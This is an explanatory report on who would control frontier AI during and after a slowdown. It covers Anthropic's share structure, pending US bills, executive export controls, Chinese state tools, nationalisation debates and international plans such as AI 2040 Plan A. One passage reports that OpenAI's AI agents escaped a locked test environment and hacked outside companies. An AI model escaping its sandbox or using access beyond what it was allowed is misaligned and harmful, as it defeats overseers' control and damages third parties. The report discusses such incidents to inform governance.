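# Handing over control of a frontier technology after a slowdown

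## What is being handed over, and why would a slowdown change who holds it?

A frontier technology is the most advanced form of a technology, which only a few organisations can build. The atomic bomb was one in 1945. The main example today is frontier AI, the most capable artificial intelligence models, which a few companies train, most of them in the United States and China. Control of such a technology can change hands, as it did when the American bomb project passed from the army to a civilian commission after the Second World War. A change of control became a pressing issue for AI in 2026, when the heads of several leading companies began to call for slower development.

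The developer is the organisation that builds and runs the technology at the start. A successor is any regulator, state project, international organisation or rival developer that gains control from it. The handover is the transfer of control from the developer to a successor. Some handovers are agreed, some are ordered, and some are unplanned, for instance when a competitor overtakes a company that has stopped work. A slowdown is a deliberate reduction in the pace of development, and a pause (or moratorium) is a slowdown that stops development for a time.

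### The parts of control

Control over a frontier AI model has at least five parts. The first is the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone with a copy and enough computers can run. The second is compute, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run models. The third is the people, who have tacit knowledge, meaning skill learned on the job that documents do not fully record. The fourth is legal authority, the right to decide how the model is built and used. The fifth is revenue, which pays for the chips and the staff, so a company that loses it will soon lose both.

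These parts can move separately. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated the AI company Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Permission to supply the military, and the income from it, therefore stood to pass to rivals. The designation did not give the Pentagon a copy of Anthropic's model, and the company kept its weights, computing contracts and engineers.

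If a government took legal title to a company's models overnight, it would have formal control, the legal right to decide how the technology is built and used. Effective control, the practical ability to build, run or stop the technology, would stay for the time being with the engineers who knew the system and the firms that owned the data centres. A thief who copied the weights and had enough chips would have a good deal of effective control but no legal right to it.

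### Who holds each part today

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026, and its filing shows how finely a company can divide legal authority. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of stock. The public can buy only Class A shares, which together never carry more than 49.9% of the vote. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the single Class F share, which carries the other 50.1% on almost everything shareholders decide. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote that share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single Class T share, which it uses to elect a majority of the board. The trust has five seats, one of them empty, and its members include Ben Bernanke, the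 former chairman of the Federal Reserve.

Legal authority over the company is already separate from its revenue, because neither of these two special shares gives any claim on profits. Those go to the ordinary Class A shares and to Class N, which has the same economic rights but almost no votes and belongs mainly to business partners such as Amazon and Google. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing a say over the controlling vote.

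The founders' power also ends when the Class F share disappears, which happens once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their joint company for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, an arrangement that companies once favoured as a defence against hostile takeovers. The trust's power has no expiry date, and it is hard to establish from outside whether shareholders could dissolve the trust. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the LessWrong writer loops (2026) found no provision for this in the certificate of incorporation as it stood before the share sale, and inferred that any mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which is not public.

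Anthropic holds its weights itself, though their security is a current concern. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Its hold on compute is weaker. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers financing to help pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock on November 20. It also reports that Google bought about $10 billion of stock and still offers about $10 billion in financing, subject to conditions. A supplier could slow Anthropic down without casting a vote, by cutting off deliveries or credit. Managers can reassign staff, but shareholders can't stop them from leaving, whatever class of share they hold. Anthropic has already moved dozens of technical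 staff from building capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are following.

### The calls to slow down

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Chief executive Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A week later, employees of the leading laboratories published a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, so that society would have "the option to buy time to address emerging risks" (quoted in Reece 2026).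 They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI similarly said that acceleration might eventually require the world to pace its progress, in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies should already be slowing down, for two reasons. AI had begun to do much of the work of building its own successors (recursive self-improvement), and the OpenAI incident showed how a swarm of more capable agents might cause a catastrophe. He proposed three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators the same access as an employee, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on speed, with government support where the law makes such coordination difficult. Third, democratic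 governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Training continues throughout, so the plan is a slowdown rather than a pause.

Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft agreed within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia dissented. White found mixed reactions among policymakers in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that commercial racing is dangerous but asked why the industry should be allowed to police itself, since the man proposing the slowdown ran the leading company.

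Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), partly answers that objection by proposing to put the decision into law. It calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable and outlines legislation for companies at or near the frontier. According to Parekh, companies would assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and government or licensed testers could block both release and internal training. Embedded evaluators would be legally required. Companies could not train or deploy a model above certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety, and they would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), Anthropic has adopted a 14-day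 wait for itself and has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

These proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Some readers doubted that the delay was real, and one commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether outsiders could tell a real pause from the ordinary gap between two training runs. At present they probably can't, which is one reason to want evaluators inside.

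### How a slowdown moves control

A slowdown gives institutions time to form. A regulator needs staff, a budget and some understanding of what it regulates, and when models change every few months, that understanding is always out of date. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes a treaty that caps the computing power used in training. The signatories would set up a new organisation when the limit begins, so the successor would exist because of the slowdown. After a fixed period, it would specify the conditions for relaxing the limit.

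*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the November proposal in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In that forecast, a 60-day wait before using each new AI model for research delayed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are small because research continues during each wait with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The result depends on one forecasting model of a process that nobody has yet observed. Still, 126 days is well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for, and is very little time to build a competent agency.

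A slowdown also needs an enforcer that can detect a breach and stop it. Each laboratory may prefer that all of them slow down, yet each loses if it slows alone, and the signatories of the July letter acknowledged this when they cited "intense competitive pressure". A body that can forbid a training run has a veto over the frontier, and therefore formal control, even if it never writes code and the weights never leave the developer's servers. That control becomes effective when the enforcer also controls something physical. Finke describes proposals in which the signatory states hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt development by withholding its key. Finke's own analysis assumes that no such keys exist, which leaves a great power with little reason beyond reputation to keep its promise.

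The third way involves no transfer at all: followers catch up. Finke takes the United States to be about seven months ahead of China, the next closest state. Suppose the leader stops for twelve months and the rival keeps its pace. After seven months the rival has drawn level, and after twelve it is five months ahead. More generally, if the lead is *L* months and the slowdown lasts *T* months, with the leader working at a fraction *a* of its normal pace and the rival at a fraction *b*, then

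new lead = *L* + (*a* − *b*) × *T*

where a negative number means that the rival is in front. With *L* = 7 and *T* = 12:

| What happens for twelve months | Leader's pace | Rival's pace | Leader's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader stops alone | 0 | 1 | −5 months |
| Leader alone goes at half speed | 0.5 | 1 | 1 month |
| Both stop | 0 | 0 | 7 months |
| Both go at half speed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7 months |
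| Both promise to stop, rival secretly works at quarter speed | 0 | 0.25 | 4 months |

A limit that binds both sides equally doesn't change who is ahead, however long it lasts. Even an agreement that the rival partly evades gives the leader some protection, because a rival seven months behind must keep up more than 7/12 of its normal pace, about 58%, to overtake within twelve months. The size of the initial lead matters just as much. According to the passage StanislavKrym quotes from the November essay, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the leader alone stopped for twelve months, a rival that started six months behind would end up six months ahead, and one that started twelve months behind would draw level. By the same account, American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another, so a company that stopped alone would lose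 its lead to a domestic competitor well before a foreign one overtook it.

People worked out this logic in 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, which summarizes the debate that followed, describes a "surgical pause", in which the leader stops just before AI becomes dangerous, for slightly less than the length of its lead. Amodei now says that a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. Anyone who stops alone still has to keep the pause shorter than their lead to stay ahead.

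This arithmetic is crude, because a rival that learns partly by copying the leader's models would slow down once it had nothing left to copy, and a leader that came back to better chips might regain ground in one jump. It is also unclear what the months measure. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities a "lead in AI" refers to, and how a marginal advantage in models turns into power when energy, manufacturing and engineering talent also count. A developer that falls five months behind still has its own weights, chips and staff, but it can no longer use its own restraint to decide how fast the most advanced models arrive and with what safeguards.

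A leader that slows down alone could be overtaken, so those who want a slowdown keep proposing agreements that bind everyone. Such agreements need inspectors and some way to stop a country or company that cheats. A slowdown that gives the leader more protection from being overtaken therefore has to give more power to whoever enforces it.

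## Who could take control, and by what legal routes?

The power of whoever enforces a slowdown depends on which parts of control it takes. The table lists six possible successors, roughly in order of how much control each would take from the developer.

| Successor | Model weights | Compute | People | Legal authority | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator that can block models | Stay | Stays | Stay | A veto moves | Stays, but a blocked model earns nothing |
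| Government evaluators inside the company | Stay, though outsiders can test them | Stays | Stay, and officials learn from them | A better-informed veto moves | Stays |
| Public equity stake | Stay | Stays | Stay | Moves only if the shares carry votes | Part of the profit moves |
| Public-private project | Shared | Shared, with the state paying part | Mostly stay with the companies | Divided by contract | Divided by contract |
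| Full nationalisation | Move | Moves if the company owns it | Move only if they agree to stay | Moves | Moves, along with the debts |
| International organisation | Move only if it runs its own laboratory | Inspected or pooled | Recruited from many countries | Moves as far as member states delegate it | Depends on the treaty |

Staff are the hardest part to transfer, since they can resign under all six arrangements. Compute is also difficult to transfer, because a state that bought an AI company would take over its contracts with chip suppliers and cloud providers, but those firms would still own any hardware they had rented to the company.

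The US government has a lot of control over American defence companies, even though it rarely owns any part of them. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points out that it typically has no direct stake in firms such as Lockheed Martin. But it is their main customer, and it grants their staff security clearances, restricts what they may share with foreigners, can block foreign investors and places its own employees in their plants. AI companies sell to a much wider public, so the government can't direct them just by being their biggest customer. It needs legal powers to do so, and Congress has been drafting some.

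### The bills before Congress

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious proposals as of December 4, 2026, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing regime for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in force, so states would keep some authority.

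The FRONTIER Act would transfer the least control. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original bill in July with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists sponsors from both parties. The original applied to any developer that had started to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). It would also have created a public registry of large developers and treated a theft of weights or a loss of control as a critical incident even if nobody was harmed, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The revision sets no binding federal safety standards and leaves the testing to independent organisations. The government would therefore gain a lot of information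 and a veto for bad cases, while the company would keep making the ordinary decisions.

Another LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that under the July text the Commerce Secretary alone would choose the official who holds that veto, without the Senate confirmation that every other under secretary in the department needs. The post attributes this to a quirk of drafting, but the official would still have been one of the most important AI regulators in the world.

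Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, so the government could stop a release by doing nothing. Independent organisations would do the testing here too.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on November 19. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. According to Hashim and colleagues, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before any deployment, including internal use that a regulator would miss if it saw only finished products. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, could also require companies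 to limit how fast capabilities grow and to maintain set levels of human oversight, which in effect would let it ban fully automated AI research. Companies would keep their model weights and engineers but lose control over the pace of their work.

The bill's drawback is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, while the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those other measures would start in the middle of 2028. Until then, the government could stop a model but would lack most of the inspectors and standards that might help it decide when to do so.

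Other drafts divide authority differently. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted a legal duty of care for AI firms and a power to block models, in a draft that would also override state AI laws. Anthropic has circulated its own bill. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that this bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today.

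### What the government did without a new law

The executive branch acted without waiting for Congress. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Amodei said in February that it had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial supply, to force the company to remove its limits on military use. The two threats seem inconsistent, since the first treats Anthropic's technology as a hazard and the second treats it as indispensable. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems a day after the government moved against Anthropic, and the dispute over the designation went to the federal courts.

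The administration's next steps affected the sale of models to everyone. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI. *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Obernolte and Trahan, Bloomberg Government, 2026) described the order as asking developers to submit their models voluntarily for a 30-day review. The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the public market.

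On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said it did so at the government's request. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. In early August officials reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for such reviews and declined to publish it. A group of senators then asked what process and standards the administration used to decide that a model was risky enough to restrict (Office of Sen. Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026)). More recently the White House's SI Force, a task force on advanced AI, gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

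The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, calls the result licensing in all but name. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but it objects to the secrecy. Without published rules, it argues, a president could give one political party early access to a new model as a "trusted partner" and exclude the other, or hold back one company's model while a favoured competitor's went on sale. Those cases are hypothetical, but the events in June show that a government can, within days, take control of whether a model is released, and so of the company's income from it, without moving the weights, chips or staff.

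Politicians in Washington also discussed public ownership of AI companies. In June Trump said he would meet "12 or 15 executives" about companies giving something back to the public, possibly as shares. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) collects the press reports, including one that OpenAI had offered the government a 5% stake. At the company's March valuation of $852 billion, that stake would have been worth about $42.6 billion. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of each large AI company, and half of OpenAI alone would have been worth $426 billion.

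Two deals from 2025 show that such stakes can give the government very different degrees of control. The government took about a tenth of the chip maker Intel and agreed not to take a board seat, so it gained a share of the company's value but little say in its decisions. At US Steel it received a single "golden share", which pays nothing but lets the president veto decisions such as moving production abroad. A golden share in an AI company could carry a veto over training runs. A 5% stake on terms like Intel's would mostly give the government a financial interest in the company's growth, even though the government would also be in charge of slowing the company down.

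### How far existing law reaches

Three parts of American law bear on whether a president could go further and take over an AI company: the Defense Production Act, the Fifth Amendment's requirement of just compensation, and the Supreme Court's 1952 steel seizure case, Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer.

The central power of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to accept government orders and fill them before all others. Bostrom adds that the government can use the Act to make companies disclose their capabilities and, in extreme cases, to control prices. Applied to an AI developer or a cloud provider, the Act could give the government priority for computing power or access to a model. It is much less clear that it could force a company to build something new. The regulations let a supplier reject an order for an item it does not supply, and Anthropic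 could have argued that a Claude without safeguards was such an item. The original Act also included a power to requisition property, which Congress let lapse in 1953. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, observes that the remaining powers mainly concern the priority of orders.

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, which courts usually measure by market value. Model weights would probably count as property, because the Supreme Court held in 1984, in a case about pesticide data, that trade secrets can be property. The government seldom has to pay when a rule only restricts what owners may do with their property. Blocking an OpenAI model would probably cost the Treasury nothing, while taking the company at its March valuation would have cost $852 billion. Belfield puts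 the cost of nationalising the leading companies in the trillions. A government that wants control at low cost will therefore tend to regulate, license or threaten companies rather than take ownership of them.

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills on behalf of the United States, so effective control hardly changed even though formal control passed to the government that night. Two months later, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The Court found that no statute authorised the seizure and that the president could not create the power himself. Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion became the standard framework for such cases. Under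 it, a president's power is strongest when he acts with the approval of Congress, uncertain when Congress has not spoken, and weakest when he acts against its will. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents the power to seize plants in labour disputes, which hurt Truman's case.

A president who seized an AI company by executive order would have a weak legal basis, because Congress has passed no law authorising it. Export controls have a stronger basis because they rest on a statute, but Congress wrote that statute to keep technology from foreigners, and the Commerce Department also used it to remove models from the American market. Congress could pass a law that authorises seizure. According to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a bipartisan Senate bill would have the Department of Energy recommend ways to prevent or manage superintelligence, and the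 bill lists nationalisation among the options.

*Youngstown* protects companies less than it appears to, however, because a company has to sue and stay in business until the case is decided. A company that depends on government goodwill for its next release may decide it is better off agreeing quietly, and no court reviews a request that the company has accepted.

### How China directs its developers

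China's leading AI developers, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, are mostly private or publicly traded companies, and the state directs them by means other than ownership. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities if they offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion. This gives the state a veto over release like the one in the MONITOR Act, with content as a central concern. A 2017 law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and many large companies have Communist Party committees inside them.

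The Chinese state also buys small stakes that give it considerable influence. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of one of the main Chinese subsidiaries of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, which gave it the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. Regulators can also act abruptly. In November 2020 they halted the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to start.

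These tools look much like the American ones of 2026. The larger difference is that a Chinese company has no realistic prospect of winning a case like *Youngstown*. Beijing could order its laboratories to merge into a state project without buying anyone out. The engineers would still have to cooperate, and a country that is behind may not want to disrupt its most productive teams. Outsiders cannot easily tell how closely Beijing steers the laboratories' research today.

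### Should the state own the frontier?

Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the public to seize the AI companies without compensating their owners. The argument starts from the developers' own statements. An Anthropic researcher puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, yet the company continues to build it. By Ackerman's account, Anthropic's draft bill would let regulators block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Ackerman argues that the developers are either right about the danger and shouldn't own the technology, or misleading investors and shouldn't be trusted with it. Ackerman concludes that control of AI is a question of sovereignty and names the Defense Production Act as the legal means of taking it.

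Seizing an AI company under the Act would probably fail, since the Act no longer contains a power to take property and the Fifth Amendment requires payment. A harder problem for Ackerman is that the executive branch would be in charge of any American AI company the government bought or seized. Ackerman objects that AI companies are embedding themselves in the security state, but the executive branch runs the security state. Public ownership would give voters more control only if Congress built institutions to supervise it, and Congress would have little time to do so if the matter is as urgent as Ackerman argues.

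Adam Thierer argues against government ownership in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He counts equity stakes and profit-sharing "partnerships" as soft nationalisation and rejects them along with outright ownership. He argues that people learn which ideas work when many firms in a market try different things. If officials part-owned AI systems, he argues, they would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support, and would do so for political reasons. He prefers broad taxes and generally applicable regulation.

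That argument is weaker when the aim is to slow down. Market competition may well produce better products sooner, but advocates of a slowdown are worried about that speed. The US government also gained the kind of political discretion Thierer fears without holding any shares, when it decided in June 2026 which models the public could use. Thierer's point about favouritism still holds, and it applies equally to secret licensing.

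*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) also opposes a government project, but for different reasons. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence to be catastrophic by default, and it compares a US National Project with lightly regulated private development. Barnett and Scher rate the risk that humans lose control of AI as high in both. They think government control would lower the risk of misuse from high to low, because fewer people could get at the models. But they think it would raise the risks of war and of permanent authoritarian rule from medium to high, because rival states would see the project as an attempt at dominance and the project itself might be captured. They favour an internationally agreed halt. Their ratings are judgements, but they show why people's views on nationalisation depend on whether they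 worry more about terrorists or about governments.

Bostrom defends something close to present arrangements. In his "open global investment" model, one or more companies develop artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across the board), and people, funds and governments worldwide can buy shares in them. The host government still sets safety rules and can stop development until a company meets them, but it gives up some other options, for example by promising not to nationalise a company or tax it punitively. To make these promises harder to break, each company spreads its data centres over several countries, whose governments could seize them if the host broke its promises. Foreign powers that own part of the project would have less reason to race against it or sabotage it.

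Bostrom also argues that this is fairer than nationalisation, with a calculation based on the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). Suppose that the United States owns the project, that every American has an equal share of it and that nobody else has any. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's people. Line up humanity from the smallest share to the largest and plot the running total: it stays at zero for the first 95.8% of people, then rises in a straight line to 1. The area under that line is *B* = ½ × 0.042 = 0.021, so

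*G* = 1 − 2*B* = 1 − 0.042 ≈ 0.96

Bostrom estimates inequality in share ownership worldwide at 0.90 to 0.92. By this measure, stock markets spread ownership unequally, but still more widely than an American state project would.

Owning shares does not guarantee a proportional say, as Anthropic's share classes show. In Bostrom's example, ordinary shares carry one vote each and founders' shares carry 1,000. If founders' shares made up 1% of the total, their holders would cast 1,000 of every 1,099 votes, or 91%. Bostrom says that votes, like shares, should ideally be spread widely, but the model doesn't guarantee this. The promise not to expropriate is also fragile. An investor who saw the Commerce Department shut off two products in June 2026 would want more than a pledge. Bostrom also accepts that if AI advances very fast, ordinary regulation will fall behind, and officials may have to work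 inside the company or even form a partnership with it. That would bring the model closer to the state control it was meant to avoid.

Belfield's proposal starts with a partnership in which the United States and its allies would build the largest computing clusters with the companies, much as they developed the F-35 fighter with Lockheed Martin. Countries that paid more into the F-35 got earlier deliveries and more of the technology. Companies would contribute staff and capital in return for a chance to profit, which would make them willing partners and reduce lawsuits against the government. The allies have bargaining power because the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea supply essential parts of the chip industry. Oversight by several governments would make it harder for any one of them to keep the project secret or turn it against its own citizens.

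Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding hostile rivalry, keeping the peace and resistance to misuse. It comes second to a national project on security, because involving more countries creates more ways for secrets to leak, and last on feasibility. The ranking is Belfield's own, and China might not find an American-led alliance any more reassuring than America alone. The case also rests partly on the assumption that the biggest training runs will cost more than most companies can afford. A developer valued at $852 billion can still raise a lot of money by itself, so it needs a government partner less than Belfield expected in 2024.

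An international organisation would share control even more widely. It could inspect other laboratories or run its own, as in proposals for an "Intelsat for AGI" modelled on the satellite consortium. Bostrom doubts that such an organisation could keep secrets with staff from nearly 200 countries, or that the leading states would agree to join. No international body is known to run a frontier AI project today. Belfield thinks institutions on this scale may take years or decades to build, but Gould and Bostock forecast that the waiting periods Amodei recommends would provide about four months.

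## What do current plans for slowing AI say about who is in charge afterwards?

Three plans more ambitious than Amodei's would change who controls AI development for years. In *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence by a decade under what the project calls Plan A. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's proposal to halt frontier development altogether. The philosopher William MacAskill wants a group of mostly democratic countries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together, an arrangement he calls "Intelsat for AGI" in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). A fourth proposal, from Finke, concerns how a limit on AI should end.

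| Plan | Who decides during the slowdown | Who decides that it ends | Who develops afterwards | What stops the decider from staying on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | The US and China, each regulating its own companies | The same governments, by bargaining | Companies in many countries | Public research, rival developers, and each side's ability to destroy the other's new data centres |
| MIRI agreement | A council that starts with the US and China | The council, on conditions still open to debate | A globally monitored project | Each member's wariness of the other |
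| Intelsat for AGI | Member states, with 52% of votes for the US | Member states, by two-thirds for major decisions | Companies under contract to the project | Voting rules, kill switches, split model weights and a deadline |
| Finke's proposal | The signatory states | The signatories, on conditions that a new organisation proposes | Existing developers, under a higher limit | An expiry date after five years |

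### Plan A: a deal between two governments

Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors recommend Plan A but don't expect it to happen. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said they put the chance of something like it at 5% to 20%. Even if governments carried it out, he put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. His co-author Thomas Larsen, quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026), wants to stretch what would otherwise be a single year of development to perhaps a decade.

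Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Both governments order the few firms that design or make advanced chips, such as Nvidia, Huawei and TSMC, to supply only licensed customers. They then search for existing chips. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and the governments can trace many of the others through sales records. By the scenario's estimate, this search would find 98.5% of existing chips. Both countries move their chips into licensed data centres, where the other side's auditors can check how the chips are used.

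*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a scenario in which nobody trains new models at first. After long negotiations, existing companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba start again under a ceiling on capabilities, which the US and Chinese governments raise at the same time and by the same amount. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as good as the best human experts. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it would have without the deal.

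The ceiling rises under the plan because a fixed one probably could not be maintained. Arms control treaties tend to break down after a few decades. The 1.5% of chips that inspectors miss might be enough for a secret project to reach superintelligence in somewhat more than a decade. Chips and training methods also keep improving, so a dangerous model will eventually need only a computer that a university could buy. On this reasoning, the governments have to finish their work before cheating becomes easy.

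Under Plan A, companies must also publish how they train their models, though they keep the weights private. Rivals catching up is a drawback of stopping alone, but it is one of Plan A's aims, because the plan is meant to give many companies in many countries similar AI. Kokotajlo accepts that America would give up its lead in algorithms, while the deal would protect its lead in compute. An American developer would keep its weights, staff and customers but lose most of its trade secrets. It could argue in court that forced publication takes its property.

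One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that private companies would keep even that much. The reader argued that a government that believed superintelligence was coming would take over the companies, a possibility the scenario leaves out. The reader overestimates what the Defense Production Act allows, but the political point is harder to dismiss, because a government able to make OpenAI publish its training methods would have the political strength to demand much more.

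### How the two governments would decide

Plan A has no global regulator. Each country regulates its own companies and can see what the other country's companies are doing. Other states join over a year or two to form a body called the Consortium, and Kokotajlo admits that the authors "handwave" over how much power each of them gets. Alexander describes these other states as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".

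*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, quotes an episode set in 2031. A Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning while people use them. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators want a ban because they can no longer test these models fully before release. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban that covers both countries. The episode illustrates the general rule that nations prohibit whatever most of them consider unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout".

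The critique's objection is that an agreement normally replaces this kind of contest with a procedure, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is supposed to do. A government would hesitate to let its rival cripple its economy without first knowing how the two would settle a dispute. With only two parties, there is also no tie-breaker, and neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote. One of the scenario's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design, and that even a loose deal is better than none.

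That reply may be right about the comparison with today. But the arrangement still leaves the biggest decisions, such as when to lift the pause of the mid-2030s, to bargaining between two leaders at the time. Kokotajlo likens it to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact. The alliance is a fair example of rivals working together, but it collapsed within a few years of defeating its common enemy.

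### What would make the governments let go

In the scenario, each side destroys the other's newer computing power if the deal collapses. China's new data centres are in Canada and America's are in Mongolia, so that this can happen without a war. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, warns that if the destruction failed, the race would resume with far more compute than before. How much danger that adds depends on how bad things would have been anyway, so someone who already thinks extinction is 99% likely would see little added risk, while someone who puts it at 10% could see a lot.

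The threat of destruction protects the two governments from each other, but it gives citizens little protection from their own government. To protect citizens, the plan relies mainly on openness. If everyone can read how a company trained its model, a president would find it hard to have secret loyalties built into it. Kokotajlo said, when asked, that this would not be enough to stop a president who wanted to be a dictator.

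A commenter on the critique argues more generally that, for any plan that spreads power, the people in charge would prefer an otherwise identical plan without the protections. On privacy, for example, the critique says the scenario allows 100,000 top-grade chips worldwide to serve customers without keeping any record of what they ask. Another 100 million would delete records only some of the time, and 100 billion would have no such protection. If every category were full, about one chip in a million would be fully private. The scenario's author answered that the plan would still work with far more private use, and that governments could abuse their position under the rival plans too. Both answers seem true, but neither gives the two governments a reason to choose the more private version.

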